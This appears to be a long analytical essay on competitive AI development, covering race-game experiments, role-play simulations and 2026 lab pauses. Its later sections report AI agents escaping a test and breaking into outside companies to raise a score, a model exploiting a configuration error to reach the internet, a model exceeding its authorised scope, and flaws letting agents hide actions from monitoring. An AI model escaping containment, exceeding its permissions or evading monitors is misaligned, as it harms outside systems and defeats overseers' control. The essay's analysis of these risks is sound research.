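Accidents and cascades begin with nonlinear growth. The computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024, but nobody can tell from that which abilities will appear next. Steady improvement can also look sudden. If a task has ten steps and a model's success rate on each rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing the whole task jumps from 11% to 60%.

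Feedback between AI systems adds to the uncertainty. Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so mistakes can build up from one generation to the next. They also use AI to test other AI for safety, and the testing model might miss flaws that it shares with the model it tests.

Cascades become more likely when many organisations depend on the same model. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a different AI system, and each system has an independent 1% chance of failing on any day. On an average day one system fails, and the other hospitals can take the affected hospital's patients. If all the hospitals use the same system, the average number of hospitals affected per day stays the same, but on one day in a hundred they all lose the system at once. A race that leaves a few firms supplying everyone would therefore make this kind of failure more likely, even if each model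 were as reliable as before.

The first of three lessons that Kolt and colleagues draw for regulators is to act early and on a large enough scale, as governments do when they close borders before a disease has spread. Human inspectors may be too slow for AI systems in wide use, so automated oversight may be necessary despite its risks, including blind spots that an AI checker may share with the AI it checks.

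They recommend structuring rules so that they can change as evidence arrives, with broad standards instead of detailed lists. But flexible rules can become weaker as well as stronger. One of their examples is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. If competition drives the revisions, adaptable rules could drift as a lab's testing can.

They also want a lower threshold of evidence for risks that can spread. Regulators might act on the first results of a safety test without waiting for a full study, because delay can do much more harm than an unnecessary precaution. Suppose a safeguard causes losses of 10 points a month, and a possible harm starts at 10 points and doubles every month. Waiting six months would avoid 60 points of losses but let the harm grow by 630. If the safeguard would stop the harm, acting early is therefore better when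 the danger has more than about a 10% chance of being real. If the harm grew by only 10 points a month, acting early would be no better than waiting, even if the danger were certain.

This is a good argument for acting early against harms that multiply, but regulators have to know which harms those are and allow for firms adapting to the rules. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that firms may split up or relabel products to avoid a high-risk category, so compliance improves while the harm moves elsewhere. The paper bases this on how complex systems behave and doesn't measure how often it happens.

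### Chosen risk and drifting risk

In Armstrong and colleagues' contest model, a team picks its safety level and knows the chance of disaster that results. In Rasmussen's model, the safety level instead results from many small decisions by people who may believe they are still safe.

A fine may not deter a manager who underestimates the risk of an accident. Suppose a shortcut saves a firm $1 million and carries a 5% risk of an accident, for which the fine is $1 billion. A manager who knows the risk calculates an expected fine of $50 million and doesn't take the shortcut, but one who thinks the risk is one in 10,000 calculates $100,000 and takes it. A larger fine might encourage managers to investigate the risk, but it can't correct their estimates by itself.

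Barkett and colleagues therefore recommend changes inside the organisation. Safety staff should be able to stop a release without approval from the managers who want to ship it. Each new model should need its own evidence of safety, whatever happened with earlier ones. Outside investigators should publish what they find, and staff should be able to report problems anonymously.

Such measures won't help much if executives understand the danger and accept it to stay ahead. In that case, it would matter more to change the payoffs or reach an agreement that also binds rivals. Agreements can also reduce drift by relieving the pressure that causes it. But if two firms promise to stay within a safe limit and one drifts past it without realizing, the agreement may fail because the other firm thinks the breach was deliberate and starts racing.

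### How much of this applies to AI firms?

The theories have some support in other industries. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found the normalization of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Perrow cites a study of chemical plants that measured complexity and coupling and supported his theory. Both kinds of evidence could overstate the danger, because investigators usually study organisations after an accident and, as Perrow points out, nobody investigates the plants that had the same conditions and no accident.

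Experiments on AI models have shown that training on AI-generated data can make later models worse, and that a model trained to write insecure code can start giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. These results support Kolt and colleagues' concern about feedback and cascades, but the experiments did not test how decisions drift inside a company.

Perrow's and Rasmussen's theories and high-reliability theory have so far been applied to AI firms mostly by analogy. Barkett and colleagues believe theirs is the first sustained attempt to apply the normalization of deviance to leading labs, and they admit that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers have resigned and labs have revised their safety policies, but both could also happen at labs that were learning from experience. The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked outside systems, shows that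 containment failed but does not show that standards had slipped beforehand. AI labs also talk about these dangers far more than NASA or Boeing did before their accidents, though awareness may not be enough to prevent them.

Barkett and colleagues propose comparing each revision of a lab's safety policy with the events that preceded it. Changes should follow new safety evidence if labs are learning, while rules should loosen after competitors act if standards are drifting. But a lab that deliberately accepted more risk to keep up would also loosen its rules after a rival's release. To tell drift from a decision to accept more risk, researchers would need to know what the people who approved the change believed about the danger, which usually requires internal records like those investigators obtained after the *Challenger* disaster.

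## Laboratory experiments and simulation exercises

Researchers cannot assign some AI labs to a race and others to a monopoly to compare how careful they become, so they have paid volunteers to play simple race games, had language models play the same games, and asked experts to play the roles of governments and firms. Researchers can then observe choices that a theorist would have to assume, although they still write the rules and set the payoffs.

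### A race for paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, and 340 of them finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Each participant played a company racing against another participant's company, and earned £2 plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their choices.

In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The round payoffs came from Han and colleagues' evolutionary model, so unsafe development always earned more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody could plan for a known last round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

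Only a winner, or two tied players, faced any danger. A winner who had always been unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything earned in the race, depending on the group. One who had been unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

The table shows how often people chose unsafe development from the second round on. The last two columns give the average race earnings, calculated with the paper's formulas, for two players who never changed their choice.

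| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Both always safe | Both always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | £1.18 | £1.22 |
| 60% | 55.8% | £1.18 | £0.54 |
| 90% | 56.4% | £1.18 | £0.14 |

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference.

It is surprising that people chose safety no more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, because the two groups faced very different incentives. If both players are limited to being always safe or always unsafe, both groups are in a stag hunt. At 60%, safety has the higher expected payoff only if the rival is more than about 68% likely to be safe. At 90%, it has the higher expected payoff if the rival is more than about 3% likely to be safe.

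The players may not have worked this out, or may not have thought a pound was worth the effort. A firm with billions at stake would have more reason to work it out, so the result is weak evidence about how labs respond to danger. But it counts against models in which ordinary players respond sharply to payoffs. In the standard version of the four-strategy evolutionary model, unsafe conduct almost disappears between 60% and 90%. The version that best fits the data assumes that payoffs hardly matter, with an imitator copying someone who earned ten points more only about 52% of the time.

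The 10% group behaved somewhat less safely than the others, but Fernández Domingos and Han added it later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other groups. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

### Rivals, position and temperament

The rival's last move better predicted what players would do. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. Part of this effect may reflect differences between pairs, since two players who both like risk will seem to be copying each other. When Fernández Domingos and Han accounted for each pair's general level of unsafe play, the effect of the rival's last move on players who had just been safe fell by more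 than half and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both players had just chosen safely, being one step further behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an unsafe choice, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. This result is barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis includes each player's first move. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to make another. Across all situations, position made no clear difference.

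Unsafe moves put players ahead, so the leaders include many habitual risk-takers. This could hide a real tendency for players to take more risks when they fall behind. Randomly giving some players a head start would test this better. Such a tendency is plausible because earlier tournament experiments found that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win.

Participants' attitude to risk did not help to predict how safely they behaved. Before the race, they chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. *Humans Are More Diverse*, an August 2026 paper that reanalyses the data, found practically no correlation (−0.015) between this choice and unsafe behaviour. If executives are similar, replacing bold ones with cautious ones might change little, though a single choice of gamble for small stakes is a crude measure of attitude to risk.

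Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure. That may be good advice, but their experiment can't show that, because they varied the risk and kept the competition the same. Every participant had one rival and the same prize. To find out how much of the unsafe conduct came from having a rival, they would also need participants who developed the technology alone.

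The experiment also protected losing players from the winner's recklessness, whereas in the contest models a catastrophe hurts everyone. Volunteers might take more care if their choices could cost a stranger money, or less if they bore only part of the loss. The experiment can show how people respond to one set of payoffs, but AI firms may face different ones.

### Language models in the same race

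*Humans Are More Diverse* put seven language models in the same two-player race. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, ten at each level of risk. The table gives the share of unsafe choices for five of the models. The figures for people again leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
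| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The other two models were Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Sonnet 5 was unsafe in 22% of the first five rounds, averaged over all risk levels.

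GPT-5.4-nano looks the most human on average, but it seems to choose its moves differently. The researchers trained a program to predict each player's next move from the state of the race. The rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people but 7% for GPT-5.4-nano, and no other single factor predicted GPT-5.4-nano's moves well either. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to people on this measure, at 51%, though it was unsafe much less often.

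The models also varied less from one race to the next than people did. The researchers sorted the first five rounds of each race into eleven common patterns, and people played all eleven. Every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two of the patterns, and 95% of those by GPT-5-nano fell into three.

Two of the language models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, also played races with three, four or five companies. In the evolutionary model, unsafe conduct spreads over a wider range of risks when there are more competitors. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither became steadily less safe as the number of companies grew. This isn't a fair test of the theory, because larger races also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and each condition had only ten races.

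In these larger races, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. But when the instructions described its chief executive as a keen risk-taker, it was unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading or tied. As with the volunteers, this reversal may be because players that took risks had moved into the lead.

### Can models stand in for people?

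Researchers can use language models in place of human subjects and run thousands of races without recruiting anybody. But if a model nearly always plays the same way, 30 races are more like one person playing 30 times than like 60 different people playing in pairs. Running more races makes the estimate for that model more precise but doesn't show how people differ.

Playing against a copy also removes much of the problem the race is meant to pose. Human players had to guess how a stranger would act, but if both copies act alike, a safe model will usually meet a safe rival. Such a pair does best by being unsafe when the risk is 10% and safe when it is 90%, which is roughly what Claude Opus 5 did.

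Small changes in wording can matter more than the payoffs. Unsafe conduct rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, when the instructions described the most risk-loving executive instead of the most cautious one. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, also played the same race presented as different stories. It never acted unsafely in the version about technology companies but did so about a third of the time in another.

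Qwen2.5-7B may not have understood the game. It was correct 97% of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22% of the time when updating the state of the race and 17% when calculating expected payoffs. The researchers did not give this test to the seven models in the main comparison. Newer models would probably do better, but a sensible-looking move doesn't prove that a model is following the race.

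Models are therefore more useful for preparing an experiment than for replacing its human subjects. A researcher could use them to find confusing instructions or to check whether a result depends on the story used to present the game. The behavior of AI agents in races may itself matter if labs let them make decisions about research, but studying it would require testing those agents in realistic work, where unsafe options aren't labeled.

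### Experts playing governments and firms

An exercise with expert players can include spying, treaties and military attacks, which a two-button experiment leaves out. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that they ran 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 of the 43 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

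Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. In a turn, every team can take two policy actions, which can be almost anything the players think of, and divides its research effort among the technologies on a chart. Teams commit to their choices before seeing anyone else's and can keep some secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often with dice.

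The final technology is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each team that deploys it rolls dice to determine whether its system is safe, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. With a 20% chance of failure per system, for example, three deployments would carry a 49% risk of a bad ending. Deployment by several teams is therefore much more dangerous than deployment by one, so the extra loss, *y* in the two-player models, is large.

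Teams raced anyway. The frequencies in this table are as exact as the paper gives.

| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| A team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns | never |
| Companies raced each other when all research was public | almost always |
| The side that was behind attacked to stop the leader | in quite a few games |
| China seized Taiwan's chip factories, mainly for computing power | in about a third of the most recent games |
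| Players agreed to slow down or develop the technology together | in a few games, usually with at least one side cheating |
| Someone used nuclear weapons | in a few games |

In almost every game, the facilitators offered teams the choice to delay. Many players already knew about the dangers of AI, and those playing companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but then cut corners near the end.

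Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that good endings almost always required coordination between competitors. Players had the best chance of success when they recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification. Pausing before building the final technology also often prevented catastrophe. It seemed especially important to agree that whoever won would leave the other side's government and values alone, because a state that expected to lose its independence had little reason to let its rival finish the technology.

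This supports the claim in the deterrence models that fear of a rival's victory can provoke an attack. It also suggests a remedy that a simple agreement to slow down leaves out. A credible promise that the winner won't dominate the loser would make losing less frightening, as lower enmity does in the contest models. The facilitators don't know how anyone could enforce that promise once one side had the technology.

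### How much do the rules decide?

Some of these results follow partly from the design. The game's creators wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, and then observed that governments usually reacted too late. The result is still informative because the players could have acted earlier, but under other rules the same players might have kept up. The creators also made AI advance faster than they expected, although they say actual progress has been closer to the game's pace than to their forecasts.

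The refusal to delay may have a similar cause. A workshop has to end, and several teams often deployed on the final turn. As in a repeated game with a known last round, a team that waited had no later turn in which to benefit. Players also face no real consequences if humanity is lost in the game. This makes it hard to tell whether teams deployed because competition overcame real concern about safety or because they wanted to see how the story ended. Running some sessions with an unknown stopping time, as in the volunteers' race, would help separate these explanations.

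The evidence also comes mainly from three people who helped to design the game, ran the sessions and wrote the paper. They kept written records of only 17 of the 43 games and relied on memory for much of the rest. They acknowledge these biases and say they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. Because the paper gives vague frequencies such as "quite a few", readers cannot check how strong each pattern was.

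Conclusions about China need particular care because the games show how their players imagine the Chinese government would behave, which is a poor substitute for evidence about the government itself. Players tended to portray it as at least as careful about safety as the American government, and the facilitators became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement protected Western countries' independence. But the players were mostly American and European, and many felt less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. The facilitators held 28 of the games in Britain or the United States, eight online and none in mainland China.

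TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a later session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which raised the chance of an invasion of Taiwan. In one turn, when human-level AI was close, no team spent anything on safety research. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a system without knowing whether it was safe, and it escaped and killed everyone.

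TIME points out that the game's designers think extremely powerful AI will probably arrive within a few years and be dangerous, and that they built both beliefs into the rules. Gruetzemacher, who ran the session, told the magazine that he wanted players to leave with a stronger sense of how quickly things could go wrong. That is a reasonable aim for a training exercise, but the game may be a poor forecast even if it works well as a warning.

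Some patterns recur in exercises run by other organisers. Secret sabotage, for example, also occurs in MIRI's tabletop games, which makes it less likely to be one facilitator's invention. However, people worried about AI catastrophe designed both sets of games and may share blind spots.

Simulation exercises are better at finding possible moves than at estimating how likely they are. If a team discovers that it can comply with a treaty's limits on chips while stealing its rival's latest model, negotiators can try to close that loophole, even if players exploit it in only one game. To estimate how often real states would exploit it, a researcher would need players with the same information, duties and fears as real leaders.

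Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he began a series of classified planning exercises about the possible arrival of AGI. Officials from the departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, among others, met in the White House Situation Room and played out American and Chinese moves against each other. They knew their government's procedures and secrets far better than players in a workshop could, but they still had to guess how Chinese leaders would rank the outcomes. Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended.

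## What AI firms and governments have done since 2023

In the role-playing games, no team ever delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern. But between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both earlier loosened their precautions, interrupted training, held back a finished model and postponed a new one, and gave safety as the reason.

### Shorter tests and weaker pledges

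Much of the public evidence that firms trade safety for speed concerns testing at OpenAI. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had been given six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but were getting only days with newer models. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient.

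Both reports relied heavily on unnamed sources. A shorter test isn't always worse, since software can run thousands of trials overnight, but some dangers take a while to find. One former tester told the Financial Times that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

Firms have also made their safety rules depend on what their rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

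A promise that depends on having a lead is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' formula predicts, in which the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. The change could also be drift, or an honest judgement that stopping while others continued would let a more careless developer take the lead.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. Both episodes appear in 凤凰网's *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境”* (2026), a Chinese report based on Axios. The main interruptions that followed differ in what came before them and how much they stopped.

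| Firm and period | What came before | What the firm held back | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | the July break-ins, and signs of dangerous hacking ability in its Astra model | training of models for release, and its largest planned training run | two weeks, and until 28 August for the large run |
| Anthropic, summer | break-ins during its own tests | outside hacking tests and riskier kinds of training | several weeks for the training |
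| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | a research model reached the internet | training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, October | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | the public release of that model | shelved |
| Anthropic, November to January | no incident, according to Amodei | the first stage of training its next model | at least six weeks |

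In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI named both causes of the August slowdown. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources into safety work.

The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

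OpenAI may not have fixed all the weaknesses in its systems. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research said in October that an earlier review had found several, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

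These events are fairly weak evidence against Tan's argument that a survivable accident wouldn't slow a race, because the firms that paused had suffered the accidents themselves. A company whose agents have broken into someone else's computers may face lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation if it carries on. Those consequences fall on the firm responsible whether or not its rivals keep racing, so a sensible firm might pause to avoid them even if it cared nothing for the shared danger.

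Anthropic's winter delay is harder to explain this way. The delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei said the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He said no security incident had prompted the decision, but it came after the break-ins at Hugging Face, which he had urged every leading AI company to treat as if they had been its own.

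Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model from February to June, beginning months before the July break-ins. Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. If he's right, no other act of restraint that year set a company back as far.

### What the delays cost

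Amodei argues that a six-week delay is substantial because leading American firms are rarely more than a few months apart. The short leads on Epoch AI's index support his argument. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. However, smaller research projects have continued and will make up for part of the delay.

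Anthropic's faster progress also makes the sacrifice look smaller. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of a year and worked at the doubled speed for the other 46, it would still advance 77% further than in a full year at its 2025 pace. The delay does slow the company relative to its rivals.

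Companies also kept releasing models, so customers might not have noticed that anyone was slowing down. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for a slowdown, and two more models in November, ten days before selling shares to the public. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but had released Astra 6.2 by late November, when Mowshowitz's *AI #196* also noted a well-received new Google model.

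Investors' reactions don't settle the matter. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which doesn't suggest that investors expected a heavy loss. But Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its indexes at the close. The company's October share prospectus had also mentioned a delay of more than a month, so the news wasn't entirely new. In September, by contrast, stock markets had fallen sharply when the firms talked of slowing down, according to *AI的囚徒困境 惟賴默契與互信*, an article in the American Chinese-language newspaper World Journal.

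In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, say the company's 11-day pause came at "real competitive cost" but give no figure. The pause probably did hurt OpenAI's competitive position, but only slightly. OpenAI's pauses look mainly like responses to incidents. Anthropic's treatment of Mythos and its winter delay come closer to unilateral restraint, though neither required Anthropic to let a rival pull far ahead.

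### A pause that rivals can't see

Restraint helps to persuade a rival only if the rival can see it. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the new start date. The prospectus is fairly good evidence that the company postponed something, because a false statement there would carry legal risk, but it can't show whether the work would have been ready in November anyway.

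Commenters raised the same doubt about *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong. One suggested that Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages, as it would in a normal cycle. Another replied that a fake pause would be such a serious deception that an employee would expose it.

OpenAI's September pause shows how late such information can arrive. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not report this until 23 October, a delay twice as long as the pause itself. A rival that was holding back only because OpenAI had stopped could have waited three weeks too long. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lag like that can make an agreement fail.

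Anthropic has also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model for research to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Safety work is exempt. Amodei would like the law to require every leading lab to wait 60 to 90 days.

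Suppose a lab needs 60 days of research with one model to build the next, and must wait before using each new model for that research. If it does no useful capability research during the wait, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 74 days and slows progress by 19%, while a 90-day wait slows it by 60%. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep using the previous model, and it could be smaller still if they labeled some capability work as safety work. An outside evaluator working inside the company could check for such mislabeling better than a rival could.

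### From a petition to three steps

The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind were among those who signed July's *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which requested tools to slow the whole field. According to 凤凰网, Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need for slower development with the White House. On 4 June, Anthropic had called for a mechanism for a coordinated global pause.

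John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature on the letter *Pacing the Frontier* that it helps create common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. In a stag hunt, common knowledge can be enough to prevent a race.

Criticism from inside the labs was also growing. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, accused them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* reports that he resigned before his Anthropic share options vested. Giving up money made his warning more credible than an executive's speech, but it didn't prove that his estimate of the danger was right.

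Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had acted as a devoted collective, with some sacrificing themselves for the group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

He proposed three steps:

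- Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

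Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. This step doesn't slow anything, but without it the other two would depend on trust.

Amodei thinks the pause that an open letter called for in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The pauses so far are short by that standard, since six weeks is about 12% of a year.

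### Who agreed, and to what

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk posted that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis also backed the idea. In July he had proposed a standards body to test the most capable models across the industry, and other AI leaders endorsed the proposal, according to *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026).

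Mark Zuckerberg was less willing, suggesting that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. Delaying individual models is a serious alternative, since a firm can be careful with each product without limiting the pace of the field. But Meta was behind the leading labs, so it had more to lose from a limit that fixed everyone's position. World Journal attributes the objections of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia to self-interest.

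Endorsing the same idea required little of the four labs, because each could support a limit on everyone and wait to see whether one took effect. A lab could take the first step alone, however, and Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each firm, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei says it advocated steps similar to his own first step. Such an accord wouldn't hold in a true prisoner's dilemma, but it could help in a stag hunt if the auditors gave firms reliable information about one another.

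OpenAI complained in its statement of 30 November that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. It proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and wants firms to prove that they have adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

OpenAI suggests perplexity as a starting point for measuring capability. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains perplexity as a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI has published its own progress on this measure, although rivals could learn from it.

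Perplexity would give firms a number to compare before a model goes on sale, but a limit on it would not restrain every kind of progress. Labs greatly improve models after pretraining by rewarding them for solving problems, and this can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. A firm could stay within the limit and keep racing, which is presumably why OpenAI wants other tests alongside it.

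### Can firms race to the top?

Amodei believes that competition can also spread good practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. He says that rivals become much more interested in a practice after a few recruits have cited it. This would be a reinforcing loop in favour of safety, in which competition for staff spreads practices that a treaty might otherwise require.

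Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, accepts that the effect is real but doubts that its benefit outweighs the harm. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to have this influence, which leads others to race too. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can have some of the same influence without leading. The practices most likely to spread this way are those that recruits can see and rivals can copy without giving up much, and a six-week delay in training meets neither condition.

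### The fear of losing to China

President Trump's main objection to a slowdown is that it would hand America's lead to China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* finds this claim weaker than it sounds, because Chinese labs gain a good deal by learning from American models and methods. The article estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow US labs closely.

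The effect of a slowdown depends on what the American labs slow. If they hold finished models back for an extra six months, Chinese labs have to learn from models that are six months older, so the gap may barely change. Delaying release protects the lead but doesn't slow capability growth, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. The labs could still use the new models internally, where an unsafe one could do harm before its release.

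Limiting computing power or automated research would slow capability growth and use up part of the lead over Chinese labs. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, halving a lab's compute would set it back by roughly three months, or about half the lead. The loss would be larger if the lab also had fewer chips for the experiments that improve its algorithms. The lead therefore seems large enough for one moderate slowdown, but it is too small for several in a row unless Chinese labs slow down as well.

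Chinese officials have rejected a slowdown and called it a delaying tactic by large American AI companies, according to World Journal. A country that is behind has reason to think so, because if both sides slow equally, the leader stays ahead. Amodei also wants Washington to keep its controls on chip exports while it seeks China's cooperation, so China would accept a limit on its pace and get no technology in return. In Stafford and Trager's pact, by contrast, the leader shares older discoveries to keep the laggard out of the race.

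At a conference in China in July, Xi Jinping spoke of the risk of losing control of AI and called for monitoring and international rules. China's government can have these concerns and still distrust a proposal from its rival's leading companies.

In September the US and Chinese governments agreed to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

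None of this limits the pace of development. But if an AI system escaped from a laboratory in one country, a hotline could keep the other country from mistaking the system's actions for an attack. Shared testing methods might also bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together, which matters because one unconvinced government can be enough to start a race.

### A safety pact or a cartel?

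David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of technology advisers, has accused the leading labs of pretending that the country must suspend antitrust law so that they can form a cartel. Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of established firms.

The charge deserves attention because a cartel and a safety pact look alike in game theory. Firms in a cartel agree to produce less so that all of them earn more, and firms in a safety pact agree to develop more slowly so that all of them are safer. In both cases each firm is tempted to cheat, so either kind of firm would ask for a binding rule.

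The model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* rules out, by assumption, that firms would act as a cartel and slow down together just to raise profits. It assumes that development has no direct cost and that both firms earn more when they advance together, so they would agree to slow down only if racing were dangerous. Real labs spend billions on training. If a rival's progress hurt each firm more than its own progress helped, or if new models cost more than they brought in, firms would profit from slowing down together even if AI were harmless.

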